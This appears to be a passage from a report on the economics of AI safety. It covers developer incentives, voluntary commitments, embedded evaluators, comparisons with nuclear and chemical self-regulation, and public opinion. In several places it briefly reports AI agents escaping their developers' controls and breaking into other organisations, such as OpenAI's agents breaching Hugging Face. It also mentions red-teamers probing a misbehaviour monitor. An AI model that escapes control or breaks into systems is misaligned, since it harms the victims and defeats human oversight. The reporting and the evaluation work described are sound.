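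When the developer invests less in safety, the firms make up the difference at a higher cost. This is wasteful, but it makes the product less safe only if the developer would otherwise have done more than the firms want. The firms could all gain by paying the developer to do more, but each negotiates separately. Tsoy also finds that the developer invests less when it charges by use, as developers commonly do, than when it charges a flat subscription.

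A minimum standard for the finished product or for the developer makes the product safer if it is above the level of safety the firms are aiming for. Below that level, a standard for the finished product changes nothing, and a standard for the developer only moves work from the firms to the developer. A standard can also be so strict that the firms stop using AI or the developer leaves the market.

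These results assume that accidents harm the firms that use the model, but that the developer's reputation doesn't suffer and it can't be sued. Tsoy reports similar results when the developer is liable. The analysis also assumes that more safety training never makes a model less useful. This may be too optimistic, since the classifier that Anthropic added to get Fable 5 back on sale blocked harmless programming requests more often. The analysis leaves out catastrophic risks, which a client firm has little reason to pay a developer to reduce, since most of the victims would have no connection to either company.

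### What AI users do with information about quality

Experiments with real users suggest that information about an AI system's quality helps them, but less than one might expect from Akerlof's theory. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, gave people tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each round, participants could do the task themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad. The researchers varied how many systems were bad and what participants knew about them.

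People who knew nothing about the systems used AI too little when most of the systems were good and too much when most were bad, and they learned little with practice. Showing them each system's accuracy, which was only part of its quality, helped them avoid bad systems enough to make up for a doubling in the number of bad ones. It didn't make them use AI more often.

Even participants with full information handed over only about 58 percent of their decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time, and they earned about 20 percent less than they could have. A developer that proves its product is good may therefore gain customers from worse competitors without attracting many people who would rather not use AI. The researchers chose which systems were on offer, so the experiment can't show whether better-informed buyers would make developers improve their systems.

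A second experiment tested whether people would pay for protection. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) offered 610 participants a shopping assistant that saved them money but needed their personal data. If the data leaked, an algorithm could use it to offer them a worse deal later. Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30 percent, while others knew only that it was between 10 and 50 percent. A comparison group faced the same possible loss from a random surcharge instead of a leak.

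About half the participants used the assistant when they knew the probability of the risk they faced, whether it was a leak or a surcharge. When the probability was vague, the threat of a leak put off significantly more people than the threat of a surcharge. The risks of AI are usually vague, so a developer that could credibly measure its risks might win some of these people back.

Participants then named the most they would pay for a label guaranteeing that their data would be safe in a second round. The pricing method gave them no reason to understate that amount. On average, they offered more than the label was worth in money.

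Developers can't count on customers being as willing to pay in a real market as they were in the experiment. Earlier field experiments found that many shoppers refused to pay even a small premium for more privacy. The label in the experiment was also perfectly reliable, whereas the privacy labels in Apple's app store don't always match what apps do with data. The protection covered only the buyer, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone would pay to protect strangers.

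Trust still seems to influence how much people let AI do. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about handing everyday tasks to AI agents, systems that carry out several steps on a user's behalf. People who trusted the agent more were more willing to let it do the task. Privacy worries made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for other factors. The situations were hypothetical, so the answers may not predict what people would do with a real agent. But they give developers a reason to earn users' trust that an agent will do the job well, which is not quite the same as making it safe.

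### What business buyers say they want

According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told *Fortune* that the company's commercial success follows from its goal of building safe AI, because businesses want models that are easy to control and understand.

Business buyers have reasons to want safer products. A bank, for example, wouldn't want an agent that invents figures or sends a client's records to the wrong person. *Your enterprise customers don't know how to buy AI* (Yen, 2026) reports a survey of 123 experienced managers, who had almost no tolerance for errors in finance, law and compliance and worried about leaks. But their main requests were for AI that connects to their existing systems, acts without waiting for a human, and knows their field in depth. Letting AI act without waiting for a human could make safety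 harder, since people would have fewer chances to catch a mistake.

About 70 percent of these managers didn't measure what AI was doing for their business. It seems unlikely that many could compare the safety of rival models, which is much harder to measure.

A survey of 100 senior executives at large companies suggests that Anthropic's growth had more to do with its models' capabilities than with their safety. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, found that 44 percent of the companies were using Anthropic's models in their operations and 78 percent were using OpenAI's. Anthropic had gained more ground than any other frontier developer since May 2025. It was strongest in programming and data analysis, where executives consistently cited its rapid gains in capability.

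Trust did matter to these executives. About 65 percent preferred established suppliers where possible, partly for trust and convenience. Over a third preferred closed models to those that anyone can download, partly because of data security. Wang and colleagues work for an investor in OpenAI, and the companies they surveyed weren't a random sample. Still, their findings and Yen's both suggest that buyers care mostly about reliable work and the safety of their own data.

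Many of these companies can switch developers, because 81 percent were using or testing models from at least three families. That makes them less dependent on one developer than the firms in Tsoy's model. But Wang and colleagues also report that switching is becoming more expensive, which would weaken the companies' threat to leave.

Amodei's claim is therefore most convincing for the kinds of safety that make a model do what its buyer wants. Research on controlling AI systems may also reduce catastrophic risks, if the same methods keep working as models become more capable. But a model that follows every instruction will also help users who want to commit crimes. Preventing that requires refusals, monitoring and limits on access, which most paying customers find inconvenient.

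### OpenAI's sales after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's revenue apparently kept growing. *The Business Times* reported on 13 August that it was running at more than $40 billion a year, and on 29 September Axios put the company's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion.

The second figure came from unnamed sources. An increase of up to three-quarters in less than seven weeks is hard to believe, so the two figures may measure different things. But even reliable figures for total revenue wouldn't show that customers were indifferent to the break-in.

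In a fast-growing market, new business can easily hide the loss of old customers. If a developer's revenue would have grown by 10 percent in a month, but it loses 5 percent of its business because of an accident, its revenue still rises by 4.5 percent. Borenstein and Zimmerman accounted for this by estimating what demand would have been without a crash. Nobody seems to have published a similar estimate for OpenAI, and one would be difficult to make because OpenAI began releasing a much more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September.

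Some customers may have wanted to leave OpenAI but stayed because they had signed long contracts or built their software around its models. They also needed a competitor they considered safer, and Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its own models had broken into three organisations.

The direct victim was another company, so the research on reputational penalties would predict a weak reaction from OpenAI's customers anyway. They may have reacted more strongly if they saw the break-in as a sign that an agent inside their own systems could get out of control.

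A better test would compare how existing customers divided their spending between developers before and after the break-in. Companies that use several models can move their most sensitive work to another developer without closing an account. That would not change the number of customers and might barely affect total revenue.

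## An industry's shared reputation and its voluntary promises

Customers who can't judge a developer's safety may blame the whole industry when one company has an accident. In a warning to investors quoted by Boston 25 News, Anthropic said that an incident at any frontier developer "could trigger broad reputational damage to the AI industry", even if Anthropic's own models weren't involved.

In other industries, an accident at one company has lowered the share prices of others. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, shares in other American electricity companies fell. Joanne Hill and Thomas Schneeweis found in 1983 that companies with nuclear plants lost more than companies without them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued no new operating licence for nearly a year and ordered changes at plants across the country. In 1994 Walter Blacconiere and Dennis Patten found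 that the Bhopal gas leak had lowered the value of other chemical makers as well as Union Carbide, whose subsidiary ran the plant. Companies that had told investors more about their environmental record lost less.

An accident can also help competitors if customers think only one company is at fault. The damage is more likely to spread when outsiders can't see how companies differ, and few people can compare the safety of AI models.

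### Why each company leaves the effort to others

A company that could be harmed by its rivals' accidents wants those rivals to be careful. It has much less reason to spend more on safety itself, because they would get most of the benefit.

Suppose a serious accident at any one of six developers would cost each of them $10 billion. A safety measure costs one developer $300 million a year and lowers its yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point. This reduces expected losses by $100 million a year for each developer, or $600 million in total. The industry as a whole benefits, but the developer that pays for the measure spends $200 million a year more than it saves.

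| Who adopts the measure | Cost to one developer | Its saving from fewer accidents | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | $300 million | $600 million | gains $300 million |
| The other five | nothing | $500 million | gains $500 million |
| Only this developer | $300 million | $100 million | loses $200 million |
| Nobody | nothing | nothing | no change |

A developer is $200 million better off without the measure, whatever the others do. If all six care only about money, none of them adopts it, although they would all gain if everyone did. A penalty of more than $200 million for skipping the measure would solve the problem. It could come from the government, from an insurer that charges careless companies more, or from other developers that refuse to work with them.

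### How nuclear operators policed one another

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how INPO worked. The title refers to the operators' fear that another accident anywhere could ruin them all.

About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of inspectors, including some engineers from other operators. The team spends around two weeks watching people work, then rates the plant from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face people whose businesses that plant could ruin. The operators' mutual insurance company requires INPO membership and bases its premiums partly on the ratings.

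Peer pressure wasn't always enough. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987, the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company that ran the plant a letter blaming its top managers, and the most senior ones left in 1988. Rees concludes that much of INPO's influence came from the NRC, which could close a plant if its owner ignored INPO.

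Emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s. INPO wasn't responsible for all of that decline, because the NRC also became stricter after the accident. But INPO's system relied on more than promises. Inspectors checked the work, and managers who neglected it could lose money or their jobs.

In 1979, most utilities were local monopolies that could pass approved costs on to their customers, so safety spending didn't lose them business. AI developers lack this protection. From the late 1990s, regulated utilities transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that compete to sell electricity. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Catherine Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with the rest and found that safety did not get worse after the change of owner and improved on some measures. This is probably because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, and many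 faults that could cause an accident also cause shutdowns. Competition can therefore be compatible with safety when an unsafe product also stops working. However, INPO and the NRC supervised both groups of reactors, so the result doesn't show that competing companies would have been as careful without them.

INPO helped keep existing plants open but couldn't revive orders for new ones. In 2012 the NRC approved the construction of new reactors for the first time in more than 30 years. Lost trust was only one cause of this gap, since orders had already collapsed before the accident as construction costs rose and electricity demand grew more slowly. Utilities could still earn income from the plants they already owned, but AI developers depend far more on growth, so they have more to lose by waiting until after an accident to organise.

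### Why Responsible Care achieved less

Chemical makers also responded to a disaster by setting rules for themselves. In 1988, four years after Bhopal, the main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that began in Canada. Members had to commit to codes of practice on pollution, accidents, transport and other risks. For more than a decade, the association did not require outside inspectors to confirm that members followed the codes, and it had no real penalty for those that didn't.

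Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the Toxics Release Inventory to compare members' emissions, weighted by toxicity, with those of other chemical makers. Members improved no faster than the others, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than their competitors were also more likely to join. These companies may have most needed a better reputation, and joining was an easy way to get one.

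In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that plants owned by members released about 16 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants owned by other companies. In a separate study, however, they found that members' plants had fewer accidents. One explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while ordinary pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A programme without penalties may therefore help companies do what is already in their financial interest.

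Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Michael Barnett and King found in 2008 that an accident at one chemical company hurt other chemical companies' share prices less once the programme existed. This protection can weaken the incentive to be safe, because companies have less to fear from an accident if their promises reassure investors. King and Lenox's evidence on pollution fits the description of symbolic compliance, which means meeting the form of a rule, with documents and offices, without reducing the harm the rule is aimed at.

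The nuclear operators had advantages besides their inspectors and penalties. Only a few dozen companies ran nuclear plants, and their reactors were similar, so an engineer from one plant could judge another plant, whereas chemical companies made thousands of different products. The nuclear operators also had a regulator that was ready to shut them down.

There are as few frontier AI developers as there were nuclear operators, and their technology is similar enough for them to judge one another. But the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can borrow inspectors from other operators because they have few secrets from each other, whereas OpenAI would not want a Google engineer reading its training code. An AI version of INPO would therefore need inspectors from outside the industry, and some penalty for a bad inspection result.

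### What companies promised in 2023

The Biden White House collected the first major set of promises from AI companies. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple in July 2024. Their promises included testing their models for dangers, protecting model weights, sharing information about risks and reporting publicly on what their models could do.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how far the 16 companies had kept their promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company hires outsiders to attack its models or limits access to their weights. A company scored a point if its own public documents showed it had done what it promised. The researchers collected evidence up to the end of 2024 and excluded news reports and leaks.

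Scores ranged from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI, with an average of 53 percent. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise. The company might still have kept it, for example by protecting its model weights well while keeping the details from potential thieves. Some companies that scored zero hardly develop models at all, and Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. A high score also doesn't show that a company spent more because of its promise, since it may have been doing the same things already.

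The six highest scores, all at least 60 percent, went to the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' own safety association. This could mean that the forum encourages good behaviour, but its members also have the most staff to write safety documents and get the most public attention. The clearest failing that Wang, Huang and colleagues identify is that the commitments did not require companies to report their progress, so outsiders could not tell who was keeping their word.

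### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic went further in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which became a template for other developers' safety frameworks. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, which required stronger protections for more dangerous models. Anthropic would pause development and release if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Delay is the most expensive kind of safety investment, and Anthropic promised to accept it whatever competitors did.

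The policy affected how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons, so it applied the policy's level 3 protections. These included better security and AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content.

Anthropic had also weakened some of its promises by then. In 2023 it had said it would define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy in force at Opus 4's release no longer contained this promise. Anthropic replied that it had changed how the levels worked in October 2024 and that its policy did specify which capabilities would require level 4. The original promise had been more specific and included warning signs to test for. Eight days before the release, Anthropic also dropped the requirement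 that level 3 security protect against sophisticated insiders. It said the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and much less from the few employees able to steal a model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced the promise to pause. The company now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, keeps this separation. In it, Anthropic says of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

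An appendix on competitors lists the cases in which Anthropic still promises to delay. These cases concern "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until it at least matches their precautions. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but will not necessarily delay.

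None of these promises requires a delay when several developers are close together and one of them is careless, which is when delaying would put a developer at the greatest competitive disadvantage. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. It clarified in April that it remains free to do so, but a company has that freedom without a policy.

A promise to match careful competitors can still be useful. If every developer made it and could check on the others, none would gain an advantage by cutting corners, since the others would no longer have to wait. But the promise can't get cooperation started, because developers can all keep it without any of them being careful. It also depends on evidence about rivals that a developer may not be able to get, as Anthropic acknowledges.

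In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, speaking for himself, defends the new version of the policy. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned from early on that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself. Any employees, customers or officials who trusted the company partly for that reason were relying on a weaker promise than they thought.

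Anthropic now promises more openness instead. It publishes safety goals, grades its own progress on them, and reports on the risks from its models every three to six months. Outside experts review some of these reports. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the February 2026 report's section on the risk that Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR (2026), Anthropic planned changes in response, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that even with those changes, the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, for example, that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too badly framed to provide much evidence about the risk.

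The review shows that an outsider with access can find weaknesses and publish them. But a bad review carries no penalty under the policy, and Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still make most decisions about whether to go ahead.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the 308-word White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers of checks. Each company should control dangerous capabilities during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

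The structure resembles the way companies check their financial accounts. But the accord doesn't specify what the auditors must test or who may audit, and it includes no penalties and no supervising agency. Trump called it "morally binding". Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, said it lacks the specific guidelines on tests and reports that the companies accepted under Biden, according to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. The White House gave no direct answer when asked how it would monitor the companies.

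A federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to deadlines at a later meeting with officials, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. They are to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, the board committees are to meet to review compliance, and each company is to set minimum standards for its controls.

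The accord's deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has done anything than it was under the 2023 commitments, and they give journalists and officials dates on which to ask questions. But a company can meet every deadline by appointing people and writing documents. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so it could choose ones it already meets. In this respect the accord is closer to Responsible Care than to INPO.

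### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Such access comes closer to INPO's inspections. An evaluator who sees only a finished model can miss problems that appeared during training or that staff have discussed only among themselves.

Negotiations were difficult, and both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to the Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic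 cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. Other evaluators get less favorable terms; SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its work.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The company said the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI also faced pressure from California, which sued it that same week and called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

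OpenAI's assessors have narrower tasks than METR has at Anthropic. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine their developers' control. METR will first study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful actions. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers understand what happens inside their models, which is closer to consulting than to inspection.

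The limits on what the assessors may learn and publish matter as much as the tasks. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo may report the refusal. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which of its staff Apollo may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but researchers who are not suing it have made similar complaints. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors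 can read OpenAI's internal messages.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, but their access is still clearly less than the employee-like access Altman promised. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is much of what INPO's inspectors do at a nuclear plant.

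Limited access can still produce useful results. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehaving agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October and November, METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. A developer that knows outsiders will look may fix problems beforehand. But developers choose their evaluators, and no insurer or American regulator automatically penalises a company that gets a bad report.

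### Would one developer's restraint achieve anything?

Developers who decline to slow down alone argue that doing so would do little good. Anthropic's policy says that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models and to influence the others.

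A rough calculation shows when this argument holds. Suppose each of six developers independently has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is about 5.9 percent. If one developer stops and the others don't change, the total risk falls to about 4.9 percent, which is a large improvement. But its customers would go to its rivals, who might also take more risks to win them. If the risk at each of the remaining five rises above about 1.2 percent, the pause increases the total risk.

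Nobody knows whether rivals would react that strongly. The argument also applies to some dangers more than others. If criminals can get the same dangerous help from a competitor's model, withholding it achieves little. But better control of a developer's own agents prevents them from breaking into other companies, whatever competitors do. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after such incidents without waiting for the rest of the industry.

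The argument is also about stopping, and most safety measures require a far smaller sacrifice. A developer can guard its model weights, test its agents in a properly closed system or admit evaluators without falling behind its competitors. For delays long enough to make it fall behind, Anthropic's own policy says the best solution is for third parties to oversee every relevant developer and decide whose safety arguments are good enough.

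## Public opposition and how companies answer it

People who never buy anything from an AI company can still obstruct it. They can vote for politicians who promise strict laws, or persuade a town to refuse a permit for a data centre, which houses the computers that train and run AI models. Voters and neighbours show acceptance by not opposing the company, which is different from the trust customers show by buying its products. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day may still vote against a data centre near their home.

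In the 1990s mining executives began to call this acceptance a social licence. It has no legal force, but a company that loses it may find permits much harder to get. In *Shades of Green* (2003), Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton used the idea to explain why some of the 14 pulp mills they studied in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the US polluted less than others. Stricter laws had greatly reduced pollution but didn't explain the differences that remained. These differences depended more on managers' attitudes and on pressure from neighbours and environmental groups, who could complain to regulators, oppose permits and campaign for tougher rules. However, the need to make a profit limited how much a mill would do beyond what the law required.

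People can't tell whether an AI developer has checked that its model won't help someone make a weapon, so they are less likely to press for that kind of safety than for cuts to pollution they can smell, such as a pulp mill's.

### Improving to avoid a stricter law

In 2000 the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett explained why a company might reduce the harm it causes before any law requires it to. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, and if the company voluntarily removes enough of the harm, a campaign is no longer worth the effort.

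Suppose a strict law would be worth $100 million to the public, and a campaign to win it would cost $30 million. A company can prevent the campaign by making voluntary improvements worth just over $70 million to the public, because the law would then add less than $30 million. This makes sense for the company if the improvements cost it less than the law would. If the campaign would cost only $10 million, the company has to offer improvements worth just over $90 million. If the campaign would cost more than $100 million, the company doesn't need to offer anything, because nobody will campaign.

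Maxwell and his colleagues found some support for this in the Toxics Release Inventory. Companies tended to reduce toxic releases more in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups. The researchers took higher membership as a sign that stricter laws were more likely.

The theory assumes that the public can see the improvement. If people can't tell a real safeguard from a promise, a company may be able to stop the campaign with just a promise, which is much cheaper.

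### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Makers of genetically modified (GM) crops found that evidence of safety doesn't always win acceptance. In 1996, British supermarkets began selling a labelled purée made from GM tomatoes, which was cheaper than the ordinary kind and sold well. The next month, the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE ("mad cow disease"), after assuring the public for years that beef was safe. Later that year, American soya beans arrived with GM and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers who wanted to avoid GM food often couldn't.

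Some objections to genetically modified crops were about health and wildlife, but many were not about the results of safety tests. In 2001 Claire Marris and colleagues reported on group discussions in five European countries. Participants asked who needed these crops, who would profit from them, and who would take responsibility if something unexpected happened. They doubted that regulators would admit mistakes, and often mentioned BSE (mad cow disease).

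Supermarkets gave in quickly because most shoppers saw no benefit in the GM ingredients. A chain had little to gain from selling them and could lose customers to one that didn't. The frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and the largest British supermarkets followed in 1999. The EU approved no new GM crops from late 1998 to 2004, then required labels on food containing them.

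Monsanto, the American company behind much of the GM soya, ran an advertising campaign in Britain in 1998, but a leaked report by its own pollster described support for GM food as collapsing. More research didn't change many minds either. In 2010 the European Commission summarised 25 years of EU-funded studies, which had found GM crops no riskier in themselves than conventional ones. In 2012 the German company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to the US and stopped developing GM crops solely for Europe. Monsanto withdrew its applications to grow new GM crops in the EU the following year.

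These companies could still sell their seeds in the Americas, so leaving Europe was cheaper than continuing to seek public approval there. Europe also kept importing GM soya for animal feed, and the meat from those animals needed no label. AI developers are in a stronger position in one respect, because many people find their products useful. But the case suggests that safety work will win acceptance only if it addresses people's objections and they trust whoever vouches for it.

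### What people say about AI

Most Americans want more control over AI. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 64 percent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In another poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

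Only 27 percent of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to a Bentley University and Gallup poll in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, though the question covered all businesses, not just AI developers. A September survey of 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that people tended to doubt AI companies would manage the technology responsibly on their own. Most preferred to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely.

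People who distrust AI seem to use it less. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 58 percent of people who rarely or never used AI were more anxious than hopeful about it, compared with 26 percent of frequent users. Anxiety may put people off AI, or using it may reassure them. But 62 percent of frequent users still wanted more regulation, close to the 66 percent of all respondents who did.

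Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52 percent of Americans feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021, based on a June survey of 3,488 adults. The share was 55 percent among those under 30, even though earlier CBS polls had found that younger people reported using AI more. A developer can therefore gain users while losing public support.

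Trust in governments to regulate AI differs widely between countries. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) describes a survey of 13,696 adults in 12 mostly middle-income countries. A median of 43 percent trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 35 percent for the US and 34 percent for the EU. About 8 in 10 people in Pakistan and Bangladesh trusted their own country to do it, but about 4 in 10 or fewer did in Chile, Colombia and Peru.

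Support for regulation is high, but people don't necessarily vote on it. When a Republican polling firm asked Americans after the November 2026 midterms what had driven their vote, AI came last with 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet in an NBC exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor (cited in Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

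The difference probably comes from the questions. People asked to name what matters most will usually choose the cost of living, but many will call data centres important if asked about them directly. A politician can lose votes over AI without it being anyone's main concern. AI is also becoming a higher priority. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who put it among the top five issues for the president and Congress tripled to 21 percent in ten months.

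### Why neighbours oppose data centres

Opponents of AI can vote against data centres locally. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side that wanted limits won 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Trapnell (2026) reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that several Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while others banned all data centres.

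Some developers give up before a vote. In March, an investment firm withdrew its plan for a data centre in Monterey Park, California, and did not fight the proposed ban, according to Governing.

The Ohio votes have less immediate effect than their margins suggest. Projects with permits will largely go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Limits on new data centers can help the owners of existing ones, who face less competition and may be able to charge higher rents.

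Most of the opposition has little to do with the safety of AI models. In an August survey of 1,000 Americans, 65 percent opposed data centres in their communities, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. When asked why, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed general distrust of AI and its makers.

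A company can answer most of these complaints by paying for its own power supply, using less water or building somewhere else, but these measures don't make its models less dangerous. As with the pulp mills, companies mostly improve what neighbours can see and hear. Opposition to data centres could still affect model safety indirectly if it persuades politicians that voters want tighter control of AI companies.

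### Safety work, persuasion or politics

A developer can also answer opposition by making its models safer and telling people about it. For example, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed out in the Associated Press article *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. But the pause followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents had escaped its controls, so OpenAI may have had to act regardless of public opinion.

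Lobbying may be cheaper. In the earlier example, a six-week delay cost a developer about $580 million. Political spending of $54 million would be worthwhile if it had a 10 percent chance of preventing that delay. Several companies can also split the cost, and defeating a law may prevent delays for years.

The example uses $54 million because Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI laws, spent at least that much on the midterms. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money directly to candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and others. It wanted light federal rules to replace state AI laws.

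In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them.

Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that the money not go to elections.

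The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the architect of New York's RAISE Act, who was seeking a Democratic nomination for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him and Public First spent $15 million to support him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

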